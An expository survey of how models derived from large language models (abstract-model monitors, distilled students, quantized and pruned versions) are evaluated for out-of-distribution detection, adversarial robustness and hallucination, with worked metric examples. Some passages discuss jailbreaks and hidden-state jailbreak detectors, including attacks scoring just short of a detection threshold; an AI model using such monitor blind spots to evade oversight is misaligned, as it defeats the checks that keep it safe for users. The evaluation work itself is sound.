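# Evaluating models derived from large language models: out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness and hallucination

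## Models derived from a language model, and what trusting them means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far; the software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make each token in a large body of text as probable as possible given the ones before it, by maximising the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁; θ) over the text. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer outputs a vector of numbers called the hidden state. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single token produces 131,072 of these numbers in Llama-7b, an early open model from Meta with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each.

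A derived model is one built from a large language model. An abstract model is a small probabilistic state machine fitted to the language model's hidden states. It runs alongside the original to analyze or monitor it. A distilled student is another neural network, usually smaller, that learns to imitate the original (the teacher) and then replaces it. Developers also adapt the original itself. Fine-tuning continues its training on narrower data, and quantization stores its parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory.

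Developers replace or compress language models mostly to save money and computing. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which users have very different budgets and hardware, and training a model of every size from scratch would take too much computing. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model family, therefore distil smaller models from a large one and use quantization to fill the gaps between sizes.

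An abstract model that works badly as a monitor leaves the original model's errors in place and gives users false assurance. The risk with a student model is that it makes errors of its own, perhaps on inputs that the teacher would have handled.

### Abstract models and their origins

To build an abstract model, a researcher records the hidden states that a network produces on a set of inputs, groups similar hidden states into abstract states, and counts the transitions between abstract states. If four recorded transitions leave an abstract state and each leads to a different state, each gets probability 1/4.

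The idea is older than large language models. A recurrent neural network, the standard design for sequences before the transformer, reads its input one element at a time and carries a state vector from step to step. It therefore resembles a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. In 1996 Omlin and Giles turned such networks into automata by cutting each dimension of the state vector into equal intervals and treating every resulting cell as a state. Their state vectors had 8 values, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tested the method on networks with 50 or more values. The method could not complete an automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished automata often had over 60,000 states. The paper's own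 algorithm proposes a small automaton, searches for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to correct the automaton. On the same networks, it found small, accurate automata within 30 seconds.

Around 2019 software engineering researchers began to use state machines to track one property of a network rather than reproduce all its decisions. In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues modelled recurrent networks as Markov chains, state machines in which the next state depends only on the current one. By comparing the paths that inputs take through the chain, they detected 97% of maliciously altered inputs to image classifiers and 89% of those to speech recognisers. A year later, in *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) added robustness estimates to the state machine. It could then estimate the robustness of a new input in 0.03 seconds on average, compared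 with 52.8 minutes for POPQORN, an earlier verification tool. LUNA applied the approach to large language models, where scale is still the obstacle. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) report that LUNA needs anywhere from hundreds to millions of abstract states, and they restrict their own model to the few directions in the hidden states that separate safe from harmful content.

### Distilled students and the distillation loss

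In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a trained classifier gives to every possible label. The small probabilities on the wrong labels contain information about which classes are similar, which the correct label alone lacks. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake for a carrot.

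The standard training loss combines the label with the teacher's distribution. In the form that Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, use, with p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it is

L = (1 − λ) × CE(y, p) + λ × KL(q ‖ p)

- CE(y, p) is the cross-entropy on the label y, which equals −log p(y). It is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. For a language model, y is the token that comes next in the training text.
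- KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, the sum over all tokens a of q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the student underrates tokens that the teacher favours.
- λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At 0 the student ignores the teacher; at 1 it only imitates.

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations matter. The teacher gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05. One student matches these probabilities, while another gives Canberra 0.70 but swaps the other two. Both students have a cross-entropy of 0.36 on the label (in natural logarithms). Only the second term, the divergence, penalises the swap. It is 0 for the student that matches and 0.32 for the one that swaps, so with λ = 0.5 their total losses are 0.18 and 0.34.

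Some papers write the KL divergence term as a cross-entropy between teacher and student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the two differ by the entropy of the teacher's distribution. This entropy does not depend on the student, so both versions train the student in the same way.

Hinton and colleagues also used a temperature, a number T by which they divided the network's raw scores before computing probabilities. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, so unlikely answers count for more. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a small one trained on labels alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when they added the large network's softened outputs (T = 20) to its training. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single bias value, the student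 still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student can evidently pick up behaviour on cases that its training examples never showed, which helps compression but makes the student harder to audit.

The KL term requires the teacher's probabilities, but many commercial teachers return only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this case, where token probabilities, hidden states and weights are all unavailable. A student can still train on the teacher's written answers in place of the label. But an evaluator with the same access can compare only the text that teacher and student write, and cannot fit an abstract model to the teacher.

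### Three properties to trust a model for

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the data a model was trained on. The boundary may be fairly clear for a classifier of X-ray images, but it is unclear for a language model because the training text is often secret and in any case too large to search. One workaround is to test on text written after the model's training data ends, though newer models may have trained on that text. Song and colleagues instead rewrite ordinary sentences in the style of Shakespeare, though a language model may well have trained on a great deal of Shakespeare. "Out of distribution" is therefore always relative to a reference that the evaluator has picked.

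Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs that someone has altered to cause a failure. An image can be altered by faint changes to its pixels, but text requires discrete edits to a word, a sentence or the whole input. *Marble* (Du et al.) defines robustness at one position in a sentence as the probability that the output stays the same when the word there is randomly replaced. If "that" in "I really like that movie" can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal chance, and two of the three leave the network's output unchanged, the robustness there is 2/3. A real attacker would instead look for the one replacement that causes a failure. The best-known attacks on chat models are jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request until a model that would normally refuse complies.

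Hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Researchers commonly distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Song and colleagues' extrinsic example is a model that answers a question about tomorrow's stock market with "It will rise." Their intrinsic example is a model that affirms it has human qualities. This fits the definition only loosely, since the answer contradicts a fact about the world and the question supplies no source text. Such loose usage is common in this literature, and it matters for measurement because a statement in a summary can match the article and still be false, or be true without support from the article.

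### Detecting a bad case and handling it

For all three properties, detecting a problem is a separate ability from handling it correctly. OOD detection means flagging an unfamiliar input, while OOD robustness, as Kannangara and Dutta define it, is the expected accuracy on the shifted distribution, whether or not anything flags the input. For example, a monitor may correctly flag a film review written in Shakespearean style while the model it monitors misreads a scathing verdict as praise. Another model may judge every such review correctly without flagging any. Likewise, the ability to detect a false statement is separate from the ability to avoid making one.

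Wei and colleagues point to studies in which a language model's hidden states indicate that a request is harmful, but the model answers it anyway. They cite a 46.3% rate of positive responses from Mistral, a popular open model, to the harmful prompts in the HarmBench test set. The best argument for building an abstract model is that it can use the information in those hidden states. Flagging a request helps only if it triggers an action, such as a refusal or the switch to a backup plan that Du and colleagues propose in *Marble*. But whenever the abstract model flags an input that the language model would have handled well, the user loses a good answer.

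An abstract model is evaluated on detection because it doesn't answer questions, while a student model is evaluated mainly on how well it answers them. Kannangara and Dutta report that the performance gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on OOD inputs than on familiar ones, so a student that nearly matches its teacher on ordinary test data may fall further behind on OOD inputs.

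### A faithful copy, or good enough for its use

A derived model can be evaluated for fidelity, meaning how faithfully it copies the original, and for fitness for use, meaning whether it is good enough for its purpose. Evaluators test fidelity by comparing the derived model with the original, and fitness for use by comparing it with something outside both models, such as correct answers, known attacks or verified facts.

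Whether an extracted model is good enough depends on what it is used for. Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network to accept strings in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, and it made no errors on its roughly 44,600 training strings. The automaton they extracted agreed with the network on 99.98% of those strings. During extraction, they also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The automaton was an almost correct description of balanced parentheses, which is not good enough for checking parentheses, but it worked very well for finding out what the network had learned.

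A student can also score higher than its teacher by failing to copy it exactly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, using a small set of training examples. The student scored higher than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not have done. More examples brought the student closer to the teacher and lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so better than any single one, the student became more accurate as it came closer to the teacher.

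Language models show a similar split. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and raised the average scores of the smallest by up to 10%. In mathematical reasoning, however, they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's performance and how often its answers matched the teacher's. Students that performed well also did not always follow the teacher's reasoning, but this was measured with BLEU, which scores overlap in wording, and two sound derivations can share little wording. A student may also keep its main benchmark result while losing another of the teacher's abilities (an off-metric loss).

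Even a student's agreement with its teacher can be misleading evidence of copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are often right. As a control, they propose distilling another student, by the same procedure, from an independently trained teacher. If this second student agrees with the original teacher as often as the original student does, the agreement comes from general competence and is not evidence of how well the original student copied.

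## How evaluation suites group quality and trust metrics

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that researchers run on many models under the same conditions, usually with a rule for combining the results. Most suites for language models group their tests by trust dimension, such as robustness or privacy. Researchers who build abstract models group their tests by layer, from the state machine itself up to the warnings it produces. A few suites score a derived model against the model it came from. The grouping determines which failures are scored separately and which are hidden by averaging.

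### Grouping by trust dimension

Early benchmarks for language models mostly measured accuracy, and developers chose their own tests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the scenarios they considered central, and some prominent models had no test in common. The researchers raised that average to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions.

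HELM organises its evaluations as a grid. Each row is a scenario, which combines a task, domain and language, such as summarising news in English. The columns are seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The 16 core scenarios give 112 cells, and Liang and colleagues filled 98 of them. Another 26 scenarios test particular abilities and risks, such as the memorisation of copyrighted text. The grid shows how much accuracy an accurate model loses when its inputs change. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-best accuracy on the question set NarrativeQA, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the score counted only its worst result across several edited versions of each question, such as versions with typos. According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*,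 the software has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses separate data for each dimension of trust. It tests the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to misleading examples in the prompt, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. Each dimension has three test scenarios, except machine ethics, which has four. Many scenarios compare an ordinary condition with a hostile one. The best-known result from these comparisons is that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely. Hallucination is not a separate dimension. The closest test uses questions about events after the models' training data ends, for which a good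 answer is "I do not know".

TrustLLM's *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* covers hallucination under truthfulness. The study lists eight aspects of trustworthiness but benchmarks only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Transparency and accountability proved too difficult to benchmark. The benchmark has more than 18 subcategories and 30 datasets. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs one of the study's authors, reports that none of the 16 models tested was truly trustworthy by these benchmarks. Some models also owed part of their safety score to false alarms.

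A model that refuses everything is safe and useless, so Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, score the refusal of harmless requests separately. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the tests into nine "services" under three headings:

- Safety and reliability: hallucination, code security, safety alignment and over-refusal.
- Security and robustness: adversarial robustness, jailbreak robustness and OOD robustness.
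- Privacy and fairness: one service for each.

The results support some of this grouping. Models with higher adversarial robustness also tend to have higher OOD robustness (a correlation of 0.75). Models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests (the two scores correlate at −0.39). Privacy scores have little relation to most of the other scores, so a user who cares about privacy has to check that score directly.

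Other suites adapt the dimensions to one use or one kind of model. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests 12 models for mental health work and adds crisis identification and resistance to flattery. *TrustLDM* (2026) covers language diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token.

Evaluation suites sometimes use the same category name for different tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) limits robustness to repeated runs, shifted data and accidental changes, and puts both adversarial and factuality tests under safety. TrustLLM also puts jailbreaks under safety, while Deniz and colleagues put them under robustness. Robustness scores from different suites are therefore hard to compare without looking at the individual tests.

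### Layers in the evaluation of an abstract model

The evaluation of an abstract model has three layers. The lowest layer is the intrinsic quality of the state machine: how many abstract states it needs, whether they group hidden states that belong together, and whether they cover the hidden states that new inputs produce. The middle layer is the quality of the semantics values, the trust information attached to the states. The top layer is performance on the final task, such as flagging false answers.

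When a monitor misses many false answers, the final-task score shows the failure but not its cause. If new hidden states fall outside every abstract state, the fault is in the state machine, and more data or a coarser grouping may help. If the abstract states cover the new hidden states but each contains as many true answers as false ones, the semantics values are all near the middle of their range and cannot separate true answers from false ones.

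Good results on a lower layer do not guarantee a useful monitor. An abstract model with a single state is the smallest possible and covers every hidden state, but it gives every input the same semantics value. The twelve quality metrics that Song and colleagues define in *LUNA* are therefore useful mainly for diagnosis and for choosing between designs, and performance on the final task still has to be tested separately.

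### Scoring a derived model against its source

A trust score for a compressed model does not show what the compression changed. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, therefore express each result as a percentage of the original model's. They compared quantization, distillation and pruning (the removal of parameters), using TrustLLM's six dimensions and 30 datasets for the trust part. For N tests, the retention score is

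S = (100 / N) × Σ (derived model's score on test i ÷ source model's score on test i)

A score of 100 means full retention. Results where lower is better are first subtracted from 100. GPTQ, a quantization method, kept 99.9% of the knowledge score of Llama-3.1-8B but only 84.4% of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of method and model, retained performance correlated strongly with retained truthfulness, robustness and ethics (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90). It had no significant correlation with retained safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) or privacy (0.33). With 17 combinations, a correlation must reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link with fairness or privacy remains possible.

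*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) defines trust cost as the source model's score minus the adapted model's, rather than as a ratio. After fine-tuning on healthcare and finance data, Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose by about 0.02 after training on legal and finance data. The planned overall score gave equal weight to bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, but Paramkusham ran the bias test on only some of the models and so reported the other two measures separately.

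Comparing a derived model with its source by ratio and by difference can lead to opposite conclusions. If the source scores 80 and 20 on two tests and the derived model scores 60 and 30, the ratios are 75% and 150%. Average retention is then 112.5%, so the derived model appears to have improved. But the differences are −20 and +10, so its average score has fallen by 5 points. The results disagree because averaging ratios gives large weight to tests on which the source scored poorly.

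Both methods compare scores rather than individual answers, so neither measures fidelity. A model can also appear safer because it has become less capable. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compares compressed reasoning models with their uncompressed versions, partly on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that take several steps. Small models often score near zero on AgentHarm because they cannot carry out the tasks, so the study reports those scores only for models that are capable enough. The same problem can arise whenever a student is much weaker than its teacher.

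The table shows how each suite treats unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs and false statements. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ contain deliberately altered versions of standard language tasks.

| Suite | OOD inputs | Adversarial inputs | Hallucination | Compares a derived model with its source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, Liang and colleagues | No separate measure | Worst-case accuracy over edits such as typos | No separate measure; accuracy on factual questions | No |
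| DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues | Restyled texts and recent events; accuracy and refusals | AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++; accuracy and attack success rate | Only as invented answers about recent events | No |
| TrustLLM | OOD data; a score within robustness | Jailbreak prompts; a score within safety | Datasets such as HaluEval; a score within truthfulness | No |
| aiXamine, Deniz and colleagues | 9,592 restyled or noisy texts; accuracy | AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and three jailbreak tests; accuracy | Seven tests, including TruthfulQA; accuracy | Only in a separate analysis of distilled models |
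| Unified framework, Raza and colleagues | Named under robustness, with no working test yet for text models | HarmBench; attack success rate | TruthfulQA and HaluEval; accuracy or a judge model's grade | No |
| UniComp, von Rad and colleagues | TrustLLM's data; percentage retained | TrustLLM's data; percentage retained | TrustLLM's data; percentage retained | Yes, by division |
| Trust cost, Paramkusham | None | 200 HarmBench requests, unaltered; attack success rate | TruthfulQA; multiple-choice score | Yes, by subtraction |

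### Normalising and averaging

Before averaging, an evaluator has to put the scores on a common scale. Deniz and colleagues convert every score to a range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For one fairness test they use Cramér's V, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on a person's group, and report 1 − V. For a privacy test they use the correlation r between the model's judgements and people's, which runs from −1 to 1, and rescale it to (r + 1) / 2. A given value therefore means different things on different tests. A model whose privacy judgements are unrelated to people's gets 0.5, while a model that answers every factual question wrongly gets 0.

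Raza and colleagues sort results into five bands, from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), using six sets of rules for different kinds of metric. A result's band can depend on whether the metric counts failures or successes. A failure rate of 15% falls in band 2 under the rule for rates that should be low, but the same behaviour recorded as a success rate of 85% falls in band 4 under the rule for rates that should be high.

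HELM avoids combining scores in different units by ranking models on their mean win rate, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of other models it beats, and HELM averages this over the 16 core scenarios. Mean win rate ignores the size of each win, and adding or removing a model can change the order of the others.

A plain average also has weights, even if nobody chose them. In aiXamine, each service's score is the mean of its tests, and the overall score is the mean of the nine services. AdvGLUE has 576 items and AdvGLUE++ has 38,054, yet they count equally, so one AdvGLUE item has about 66 times the influence of one AdvGLUE++ item. OOD robustness has only one test but counts as much toward the overall score as hallucination, which has seven.

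An ordinary average lets a strong result make up for a weak one. To limit this, von Rad and colleagues use the geometric mean for their efficiency scores, multiplying n scores and taking the nth root. Scores of 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.505 but a geometric mean of 0.1.

### How weights change a ranking

With explicit weights, the overall score is S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on dimension i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The example below uses real scores from *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) for two versions of Gemma-1.1-7B, pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda.

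| | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Equal weights | Fairness 10%, others 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT (unstructured) | 81.12 | 58.40 | 63.84 | 38.43 | 60.45 | **64.85** |
| Wanda (4:8) | 74.87 | 52.70 | 63.57 | 54.50 | **61.41** | 62.79 |

The SparseGPT version is better than the Wanda version on three of the four dimensions, but its fairness score puts it behind when all four are weighted equally. It moves ahead if the weight on fairness drops below about 20% and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. The Wanda version's fairness score also differs by almost 10 points from the unpruned model's 44.73, which someone who wanted a faithful copy could count against it.

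Deniz and colleagues tested how much the weights affect the ranking on their own leaderboard. They drew 10,000 random sets of nine weights, one per service, with all sets that add up to 1 equally likely, and ranked all the models again with each set. The largest weight in a set averages about 0.31, compared with 0.11 for each service under equal weights. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean τ between the equal-weight ranking and the random ones was 0.775, so about 11% of pairs switched order on average.

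The four models that lead under equal weights, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, together won 82% of the draws. This combined figure does not show how often GPT-5 mini, the leader under equal weights, kept first place. Eight models won at least once.

The 0.775 also covers every model on the leaderboard, including weak ones that rank low under almost any weights. A buyer usually chooses among the strongest. For the top 15, Deniz and colleagues compared six sets of weights, five of them designed for uses such as healthcare or coding. The mean τ between these rankings was only 0.455, and 27% of model pairs changed order. GPT-4o came first with the weights for research and fourteenth with those for a coding assistant. Both tests vary only the weights and treat the scores as exact. Most scores come from a single run of each prompt, so the true uncertainty about the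 order is larger.

Raza and colleagues' framework reports eight dimensions separately and sets no default weights. Anyone who needs a single number for a decision must declare and justify the weights before scoring, which prevents them from picking weights that favour a particular model. Some failures also override the average. For example, an AI agent's safety band is 0 if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other results. The framework has not yet been empirically validated.

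### Coverage in monitoring tools

Suites test a model at one moment, but a deployed model needs continuous monitoring. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany surveyed which trustworthiness metrics monitoring software offers. In April 2025, they searched an OECD catalogue, the research literature and software documentation. They examined 59 metrics, kept the 43 that suited monitoring language models, and checked 23 tools for them.

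Eleven of the 43 metrics appeared in none of the tools. They include perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the HHEM score, which Deniz and colleagues use in their hallucination tests. HHEM is a model trained to judge whether a text agrees with its source. No tool covered all or nearly all of the metrics, so a developer who wants broad coverage has to combine several. The survey probably understates what commercial products can do, because Helmer and colleagues mostly left out tools that do not document their metrics.

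Coverage is also uneven across trust dimensions. Helmer and colleagues assigned 28 metrics to robustness, which in their grouping includes hallucination, and only 4 to privacy. The tools most often include metrics that rely on a judge model, such as those for toxicity and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input). These metrics are easy to adapt to a new use, but their results vary with the judge's prompt and are hard to reproduce. None of the 43 metrics specifically tests OOD detection, so a developer who wants a deployed model to flag unfamiliar inputs would have to add a detector and test it separately.

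## How a detector is scored

Identifying unfamiliar inputs, hostile inputs and false statements are all detection tasks. A detector gives each case a score and flags those that fall on the wrong side of a threshold set by the developer. The score can come from an abstract model or from something as simple as the length of an answer. The same evaluation measures apply to both kinds of score.

### Detection, false alarms and AUROC

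By convention, abnormal cases are called "positive". The true positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags by mistake.

Suppose that high scores mean normal. Four normal cases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three abnormal ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The results depend on where the developer puts the threshold:

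| Flag every score below | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 7 |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the share of normal–abnormal pairs in which the normal case scores higher, with ties counting half. The normal cases at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all three abnormal ones, which gives 6 pairs. Those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score above two, which gives 4 more. The AUROC is therefore 10 out of 12, or 0.83.

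### Performance at one threshold

AUROC covers every threshold, including ones with too many false alarms for practical use. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection. *D²HScore* (2025) defines this as the rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. In the example, reaching 95% means catching all three abnormal cases, which also flags two of the four normal ones, so the false positive rate is 50%.

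Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, then measures the share of abnormal inputs that it also accepts. The detector in the example scores 33% by that definition, because it accepts one of the three abnormal inputs.

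The best detector by AUROC is often the best by this measure too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, found that the same detector was best by both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But a detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal signals. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for one family of attacks, but it caught only 11% of them when the threshold was set for about 5% false alarms on real users' prompts. The attacks' scores were clustered just short of the threshold, so loosening it enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection from 11% to 100%. A developer who saw the whole curve might well accept the extra false alarms, but the AUROC alone does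 not show that option.

At a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROC reached 0.96.

A threshold may also fail when the normal inputs change. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, the false alarm rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. A default threshold can instead miss too many of the inputs a detector is meant to catch. In *REALIS* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images at the default threshold of 0.5, because almost all images, real and generated, scored below that.

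### When abnormal cases are rare

Neither AUROC nor the two rates depend on how common abnormal cases are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. With a detection rate t, a false positive rate f and a share π of abnormal cases,

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate, run on 10,000 inputs of which 1% are abnormal, flags 80 of the 100 abnormal inputs and 990 of the 9,900 normal ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 7.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 89%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision in use to about 45%, so when abnormal inputs are rare, the false positive rate usually matters more than a few extra points of detection.

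The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is often reported with AUROC. In the seven-case example, precision is 1 when the detector catches its first abnormal case, 1 at the second and 0.6 at the third. Averaging these values is one way to compute the area, and gives 0.87. A detector that guessed at random would score about 3/7, or 0.43, the share of abnormal cases in the test set. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), on detecting visual anomalies, compares its results with this baseline. If the test set had ten copies of every normal case, AUROC would still be 0.83, but the precision-recall area would fall to 0.71 and the baseline to 0.07. Precision-recall areas from test sets with different shares of abnormal cases are therefore not comparable.

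Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) over AUROC when abnormal cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that AUPRC is not generally better for comparing models and can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. For a monitor, it is safest to report the detection rate at a false positive rate that its users can tolerate, and to calculate precision for the share of abnormal cases they expect.

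### Calibration and abstention

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. But when a model states that it is 90% confident, users expect it to be right nine times in ten. A model is calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence p, a share p are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers nᵦ in each bin b:

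calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.10. If the evaluator puts all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 76%, and the error drops to 0.02 because the overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancel out. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that the choice of bins can change which method ranks first. In their tests of AI agents, pooling results from all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

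A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. The model above is right 76% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 76% confidence in every answer, but users could not tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It needs no bins and improves both with better calibration and with better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

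A model that may abstain can answer only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk as coverage grows, starting with the most confident answers. If a model answers the five cases out of ten where it is most confident and gets one wrong, its selective risk at 50% coverage is 20%.

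The area under this curve is the usual summary, and lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise it for giving too much weight to confident errors. With ten answers, an error that moves from second to first place in the confidence ranking adds 0.1 to the area, while one that moves from tenth to ninth adds only 0.011. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers the model gives by the total number of cases, including those on which it abstains. Each step an error moves up the ranking then adds the same amount, 0.01 in this example, and the area is the average risk of an undetected failure. On five of their six datasets, this change altered how the confidence measures ranked against each other. A user who considers confident errors especially harmful may still prefer the older measure.

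AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. A model that makes many errors still scores 1.0 if it gives every wrong answer lower confidence than every right one. The risk-coverage curve is therefore more informative for a model that may abstain.

### Choosing the best result on the test data

A researcher who tries many versions of a detector and reports the best test score is partly reporting luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that when several versions are equally good but their scores are noisy, the best score is, on average, higher than the true value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of this error as the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 180, the number of configurations tested in LUNA,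 that expected maximum is about 2.71.

For a useless detector, the noise depends only on the number of test cases. With n₀ normal and n₁ abnormal cases, the variance of its AUROC is (n₀ + n₁ + 1) / (12 × n₀ × n₁), a standard result that *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) restates. Together, the two formulas show how far the best of 180 useless detectors would rise above 0.5:

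| Normal cases | Abnormal cases | Standard deviation of AUROC | Expected best of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.066 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 |

An AUROC of 0.75 would look like a modest success. Adding 480 normal cases lowers it only to 0.68, because the smaller group limits the precision of the estimate. The calculation assumes 180 independent detectors. Real configurations usually share data and components, so their scores are correlated and luck raises the best score less. Luck also matters less when some configurations really are better than others.

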